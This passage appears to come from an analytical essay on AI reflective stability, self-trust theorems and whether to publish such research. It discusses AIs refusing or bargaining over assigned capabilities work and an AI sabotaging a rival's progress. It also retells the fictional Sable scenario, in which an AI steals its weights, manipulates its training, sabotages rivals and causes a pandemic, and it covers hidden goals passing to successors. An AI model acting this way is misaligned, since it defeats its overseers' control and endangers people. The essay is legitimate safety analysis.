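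A solution to reflective stability would also weaken the agreement. The AIs would have joined because they could not align their successors, so once they could, each would have a reason to leave. They would still have reason to fear one another's successors. Unless they could make a new agreement based on that fear, a group that had been holding back might start to race. Salib does not discuss this possibility, but it is one of the clearer ways a solution could speed up self-improvement.

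### Asking AIs to refuse

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* (2025), David Manheim appeals directly to future AI systems, arguing that an AI has little to gain from helping to build its successor. The AI's company might lose the race. If it wins, the company will replace the AI that helped it and try to give the replacement whatever goals suit the company. Manheim wants AIs that can choose their own research to refuse any work that does not mainly improve safety.

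Solving self-trust would not answer most of these objections. It might let an AI pass its goals to a successor it designed, but Manheim describes successors whose goals the company chooses. An AI that accepted his argument could keep refusing even if it had a perfect method for preserving its own goals.

He concedes that refusal may not achieve much. A company can keep trying until a model complies, or punish models that refuse, and AIs may find it as hard to coordinate as people do. Commenters on the post added other difficulties:

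- A developer could use monitoring and other controls to stop a model from deliberately doing poor work on capabilities.
- A model might decide that another company's AI will go ahead anyway, or persuade itself that existing methods will probably align its successor.
- Refusal could become a way to bargain. In one tabletop game, an AI would not continue capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge of the company that ran it, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime.

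A company that trained a model to stop refusing might also remove the model's concern for its own goals. The model would then move from "cares" to "doesn't care" in the table of four cases, and a solution to reflective stability would no longer affect how willing it was to help.

### An AI that can't align its successor

A system that holds back from improving itself may still be dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about Sable, an imaginary AI that a company named Galvanic has trained. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, recounts the plot:

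1. Sable steals a copy of its own weights and runs it in secret on 2,000 chips.
2. It tries to improve itself but finds that further training would change its goals. It isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand and keep them.
3. It seeks power by other means. It replaces a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release with one of its own design, sabotages rival AI companies and causes a pandemic.
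4. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, it comes to understand its own workings completely. It writes a better version of itself with the same memories and preferences, repeats the process and rapidly becomes superintelligent.

In the story, the reluctance argument holds, but disaster still follows. Sable behaves much as Salib would expect, since it sees the risk and waits until it can align a successor. But it is capable enough to take over in the meantime. When KvmanThinking asked whether taking over the world should be easier than improving oneself without losing one's goals, Snider agreed that it should and cited Sable. Salib also accepts that AIs could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic without improving themselves.

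Sable also finds ways around its caution. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes passages from the book in which Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving math problems, so that Galvanic's next round of training will strengthen them. For the pandemic, it builds a version of itself that is smarter about medicine but otherwise crippled so that it follows orders. A system that won't risk building a more capable general successor can therefore still gain a lot from narrow ones.

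If Sable had started with a solution, its rapid climb could have begun three years earlier. It is less clear that this would have made things worse for people, since in the story they lose control long before the climb begins. A theorem about systems with clearly stated goals also would not have given Sable its breakthrough, which was in reading its own neural network. The story is fiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer only its ending as a prediction. It illustrates how a reluctant system might be dangerous, but it is not evidence that one would be.

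### Trustworthy systems building better ones

The system with the most to gain might also be the one people would most like to help: an AI as trustworthy as the best human researchers that works on aligning its successor. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, describes how such an AI could align a slightly more capable successor, which would then align the next one, and so on. No system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. If people could run 10,000 such researchers at ten times human speed, they would get 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year.

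The post also describes a version that starts with a less trustworthy AI. Suppose it reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a person a year. People could ask it to build a system that follows instructions on two-year tasks, if building it was itself a one-year task. The weaker AI could check the stronger one by holding back information, for example by asking it to forecast past events whose outcomes only the weaker AI knows. After many rounds, the latest AI might follow instructions in far more situations than the first.

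Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of process *bootstrapping* and considers it a key part of safety. It warns that misaligned models could sabotage the process, and that people might find such novel research hard to verify.

Critics doubt that the chain can start safely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than human geniuses, and that nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. According to the post, though, the first AI only needs to do year-long research tasks similar to those it was trained on. One commenter objected that this first step already assumes a solution to alignment. Conitzer points out that if people fully automate alignment research, building the AI that does it will be their last alignment work. He would rather have such a process than nothing,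 but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

A full solution to reflective stability would be very valuable to a chain that starts with a trustworthy system. Each generation could establish that the next would keep its goals, and the chain might move faster because each would spend less time on checks. The faster progress would be much less worrying in this case, because the AI doing the work would have the goals that people wanted.

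A less trustworthy starting system would benefit less, because its successors are supposed to be more trustworthy than it is, and a tiling result preserves the goals it already has. If the first AI followed instructions on short tasks but had a different hidden goal, a perfect method for preserving its goals would pass the hidden one on to every later generation.

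## Should the results be pursued and published?

A method that preserves whatever goals a system has helps people only if they can use it before a system with the wrong goals does. Step 4 of the worry is that faster self-improvement would leave them less time to do so. Researchers must decide whether to work on self-trust and whether to publish what they find. The usual guide is differential progress, which favors work that speeds up safety more than danger.

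### A day for a day

In February 2025, Demski questioned how his colleagues apply that idea. One had worried that future AI systems will read whatever safety researchers publish now, so almost any publication could do harm. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski argued the opposite. He was concerned about *slop*, AI work that looks right but isn't. When he gave models technical problems, they often returned proofs that assumed what they had to prove. A company that asks such a model how to make a far more capable successor safe may get a convincing answer and learn too late that it was wrong.

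Demski concluded that safety researchers and AI developers share an interest in making AI reason coherently. A coherent system would use what it knows wherever it is relevant, prefer good reasons to clever excuses, and recognize the limits of its knowledge. He suggested borrowing from logical induction, a framework for reasoners who have not yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. In a footnote, he added that several people he knew had long seen this as a risk because it might speed up AI development in general.

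One commenter replied that AI that produces slop is simply AI that doesn't work well. Fixing it, the commenter argued, would gain nothing because it would bring forward the dangerous abilities as much as the ones that help safety research. Safety researchers who only wanted better tools could stop work for six months and then resume. Another commenter had in mind work that would bring the helpful abilities forward by three days for every day it brought forward the dangerous ones.

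Suppose that safety researchers do one unit of work a day on their own and *a* units a day with AI that really helps. If the helpful AI arrives on day 300 and the dangerous AI on day 400, the trades compare as follows:

| | Helpful AI arrives | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Day 300 | Day 400 | 300 + 100*a* |
| A day for a day | Day 299 | Day 399 | 299 + 100*a* |
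| Three days for one | Day 297 | Day 399 | 297 + 102*a* |

At a rate of one day for one, the exchange always loses one unit of work. At three days for one, it gains 2*a* − 3 units, so it is worthwhile only if a day with AI help (*a*) produces more work than a day and a half without it.

The critic did not think the better trade was available. In the critic's view, dangerous AI mainly lacks the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly, and the same ability would get rid of slop. Getting it early would lengthen the period of useful help only if something else still held back dangerous AI, such as a shortage of computing power, and the critic thought there was already more than enough computing power.

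Demski accepted that his proposal would probably speed up AI, but he thought the time lost was not all that mattered. Developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model better at its current work, but they learn about the long-term effects much later. A sloppy model can therefore help them build more capable systems while misleading them about what those systems will become. He imagined a method that made models use their knowledge consistently. If its inventors kept it secret, a model two years later might persuade everyone to adopt inadequate safety measures. If they published it, progress would be faster, but models would judge safety proposals more realistically. A commenter answered that such a method was too central to AI's abilities, and preferred to hope for more time.

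Demski's case holds only if companies are racing anyway, disaster is more likely to come from mistakes than from AI that deceives its makers, and developers are willing to listen when a model tells them to stop. He conceded that if the leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to go on, sharing almost anything that improves capabilities is a bad idea. His critic's case holds only if the same missing ability is all that holds back both helpful and dangerous AI. In 2026, OpenAI delayed a model over safety concerns, which gives Demski some support, but it did so because of test results rather than a model's advice.

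Unlike a cure for slop, a theorem about self-trust would not help a model understand traffic or chemistry, so even on the critic's account it would leave the main obstacle to dangerous AI in place. It would bring danger forward only if the lack of it was holding back a capable system. But the safety benefits might not arrive at the same time. In a 2025 funding request, Demski hoped that tiling research would also show when an AI would trust people enough not to interfere with their decisions, but researchers might solve the part about trust between AI systems first. A delivery system that had been reluctant to install a new planner could then do so before the company had any better way to check the planner's goal.

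### What MIRI kept private

Years earlier, in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares, then its executive director, had announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme response it had seen to the question of how openly to discuss dangerous research.

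Fear of speeding up AI was only one of MIRI's reasons for its nondisclosure policy. MIRI was in a hurry, and it thought that explaining half-formed ideas took time and helped few people. Its researchers also reported shying away from ideas that might have dangerous uses. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them develop an idea first and consider its safety later, before releasing it.

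Soares explained that the danger was hard to judge because MIRI's work might turn out to be like *interval arithmetic* or like probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. It limits the error without making any calculation faster, and nobody would have a reason to keep it secret. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can.

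A self-trust theorem would certify a planner without improving it, but a system that refuses to act without a guarantee could do more once it had one. Similarly, an engineer who won't open a bridge until the error limits are known will open more bridges after learning interval arithmetic, which is a way to calculate those limits.

Soares also pointed out that the danger is smaller if very capable AI is close, since new theory would have little time to influence how people build it. That makes it less important in 2026 than in 2018 to keep the theory secret from human developers, but an AI system that read the theory might apply it much faster than they could.

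The policy covered the research MIRI began in 2017, which sought new foundations for AI that people could understand and direct, and most of its other work. Some research stayed public, including work on how to describe agents and how they reason when none of their hypotheses is exactly right. The original tiling problem was a borderline case. Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution while working on something else, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually. A MIRI fundraising post called several of its recent public results relatively small compared with that paper. Soares said he was spending little time on papers, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that anyone judged the solution dangerous. Seven years later, Demski wrote that many results and ideas about tiling were still unpublished, and he planned to publish some of them.

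The private research did not succeed. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had largely failed. He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. In 2023, MIRI turned to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. The following year, it parted ways with its agent foundations team because Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski, who had been on the team, described looking for funding. By 2025 he knew of nobody still working on tiling except himself and his students.

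We can't tell from this history whether secrecy prevents harm, because MIRI reported no major success from the private project that anyone could have misused. The drawbacks are easier to see, as MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, later called the agent foundations work a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, but said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Publication may explain part of the difference, because other researchers can only build on ideas they have seen, but one project may also have been harder than the other.

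Logical induction offers one test of the fear that publishing such results is dangerous. According to a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, the organization went to great lengths to make sure the framework was not dangerous before releasing it in 2016. Two years later, Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using it and that it had no practical relevance for them. The fear was exaggerated over that period, though in 2025 Demski proposed making the framework practical.

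### Secrecy when AI can prove theorems

Withholding a result works only until someone else finds it. In May 2025, while Demski was preparing his own results, James Payor posted *Working through a small tiling result* on a public forum. AI has since made independent discovery much easier. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. If a tiling theorem were a problem of this kind, keeping it secret might delay its rediscovery by only a few weeks.

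Demski thinks that new tiling theorems need new ideas as well as proofs. For example, the proof of his own main theorem took only four short steps once he and his colleagues had settled on an assumption they call faith in joint argmax. The difficult part was finding an assumption strong enough to support the conclusion and believable enough to be worth making. He says that some of the remaining goals are ready for mathematicians to work on, but that the larger project takes philosophical skill.

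How long secrecy can delay other groups depends on how much of this work AI can do. Suppose another group would need two years to find the right ideas and one year to prove the theorem. If AI can do the proof in a week, secrecy still delays the group by about two years. If AI also makes the search for ideas ten times faster, the delay falls to about eleven weeks.

Evidence from the summer suggested that AI was weaker at coming up with ideas. In a study that Clark describes, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The papers' authors reviewed its attempts and rejected both. The model had settled on narrow approaches early, had trouble abandoning them and contributed nothing new.

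The study tested only one model, however, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The ten problems that OpenAI's model solved are also evidence against the study's conclusion. Clark writes that they may be a sign of creative intuition, or may show only that AI can solve very hard problems once people have chosen the direction. Mathematicians knew in advance what would count as a solution to those problems, but tiling researchers are still arguing about which assumptions a real system could satisfy, and Clark considers it unresolved whether AI can come up with its own questions. A tiling result could therefore stay secret for longer than a proof of a famous conjecture, though probably for months rather than decades.

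AI can increasingly supply proofs, so anyone who still wanted secrecy would have to withhold the definitions and assumptions. But other safety researchers need these most, because they determine whether a theorem describes any real system. Secrecy would also be least effective against the most concerning systems, those able to redesign themselves. Such an AI is likely to be good at this kind of research, and if Christiano is right that people can hand the problem to it, it could also solve the problem for its own purposes.

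The case for publishing today's results is strong. No delivery system could use them to approve a new planner, so publishing them exposes their weaknesses at little risk. A method that worked on a trained neural network would be a harder case, because a reluctant system could use it immediately. Its discoverers might show it first to people who check AI systems. MIRI wanted to keep that option. A commenter on Demski's post proposed sharing ideas with a few trusted people, then taking them to the leading companies shortly before the critical stage. Demski thought waiting was hopeless, because training keeps getting more expensive and outsiders will find it increasingly hard to influence the companies.

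### Designs that need less self-trust

Researchers could also look for systems that are safe without a full solution. One option is to keep the top level of a system's learning unchanged, the part that governs how everything else learns. The delivery company might lock the program that trains and selects planners but let the planners become as capable as they can. The Darwin Gödel Machine works roughly this way. Because the top level is never replaced, the system doesn't need to establish that a replacement can be trusted. Supporters hope that this would make it easier to show what the system will learn, and that such a system could be powerful enough to protect people from more dangerous AI.

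Locking the top level prevents it from ever improving, and doesn't determine what goals the planners will have. Demski objects that a fixed learning process can produce an agent inside the system with its own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the process would eventually learn doesn't help much, because any interesting system would take too long to get there. A planner able to write and run software on other computers could also build a successor outside the locked program. One supporter of fixed designs replied that a good enough guarantee would have to rule out such planners, but doubted that people could work out within two decades how to train a system like that.

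Demski's funding request gives a reason to study tiling even if nobody intends to let a system rewrite itself. If the system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are effectively its adversaries and have to stop it every time it tries.

Most current alignment work is *unreflective alignment*, which makes a different sacrifice. It aims for good behavior but makes no claim about what a system would value after thinking hard about its own values. Training a chatbot to be helpful and honest makes bad answers rarer, but it doesn't show what the chatbot would conclude if it spent a year resolving every conflict between helpfulness and honesty.

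Unreflective alignment is attractive because alignment meant to survive such reflection is very hard to achieve. A system's makers have to get its values right at the start if it will keep them permanently. If it is meant to accept corrections instead, they have to make that willingness last, which may require a delicate balance of preferences. Unreflective alignment requires less, but certain lines of thought would still ruin the system's good behavior, and people have to keep the system from following them.

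Developers may find it harder to keep AI obedient as it takes on longer tasks. A delivery system that plans a month of routes has to notice when a plan is failing, reconsider it in light of its larger goal, and try something else. Ideally, it would reconsider a plan exactly when doing so would change the plan. If it applied the same habit to the instruction to obey the dispatcher, it would reconsider that instruction exactly when doing so would lead it to stop obeying.

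This argument depends on four claims: long tasks require stepping back, the habit spreads to other subjects, it leads the system to examine its values, and examining them changes them. Even if each claim has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is only about 41 percent. People are a partial counterexample, since they readily give up on a failing proof but can go years without reconsidering their priorities. Researchers could test the claims separately, for example by measuring whether models trained on long tasks in one field also step back more often in others.

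An unreflectively aligned system might well rewrite itself into something its makers never wanted, and no correct theorem about self-trust could show that its present values would last. Unreflective alignment is better suited to improvement directed by a company, because engineers can align each new model again. It offers much less protection once AI systems build their successors without human help.

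### Slowing development directly

Withholding a theory slows only the systems that are waiting for it, whereas training new models more slowly affects careful and careless systems alike. In the summer of 2026, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Clark reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an uncontrolled acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

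Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the other leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company really wanted to slow down. Anthropic did temporarily change its pace in some ways before September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. He also wanted companies to spend the extra time on serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

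Anthropic indicated that it might go further and promised to say more about how it would contribute to coordination between companies. Coordination matters because a delay at one company achieves little if another can reach the same capability level first. *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed an international slowdown, defines pacing by when AI above a certain capability level appears within a country or internationally.

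Even at the company that slows down, a short delay may set research back by less than the length of the delay. Suppose a company waits 14 days before using each new model for its own research. If a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than the old one, they lose the equivalent of 2.8 days of work at the old speed by waiting. They could do that work in about 2.3 days with the new model, so each wait sets the research back by about 2.3 days.

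Eleven weeks of secrecy about self-trust is longer than a few days' slowdown in training, but it would delay only a system that was holding back for lack of the theorem and couldn't find it for itself. People outside the group with the secret would also have to do without the theorem during those weeks. A slowdown in training gives those people more time and lets them keep the theory. If the leading companies agreed to a slowdown of a year, researchers could use some of that time to work on self-trust, and open publication would let more people look for mistakes.

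The theory could also end a slowdown. Companies that have paused to wait for evidence of safety will be under pressure to accept the first evidence that arrives. They might treat a proof that the next model will keep the previous model's goals as permission to resume training, even if nobody has established what those goals are.
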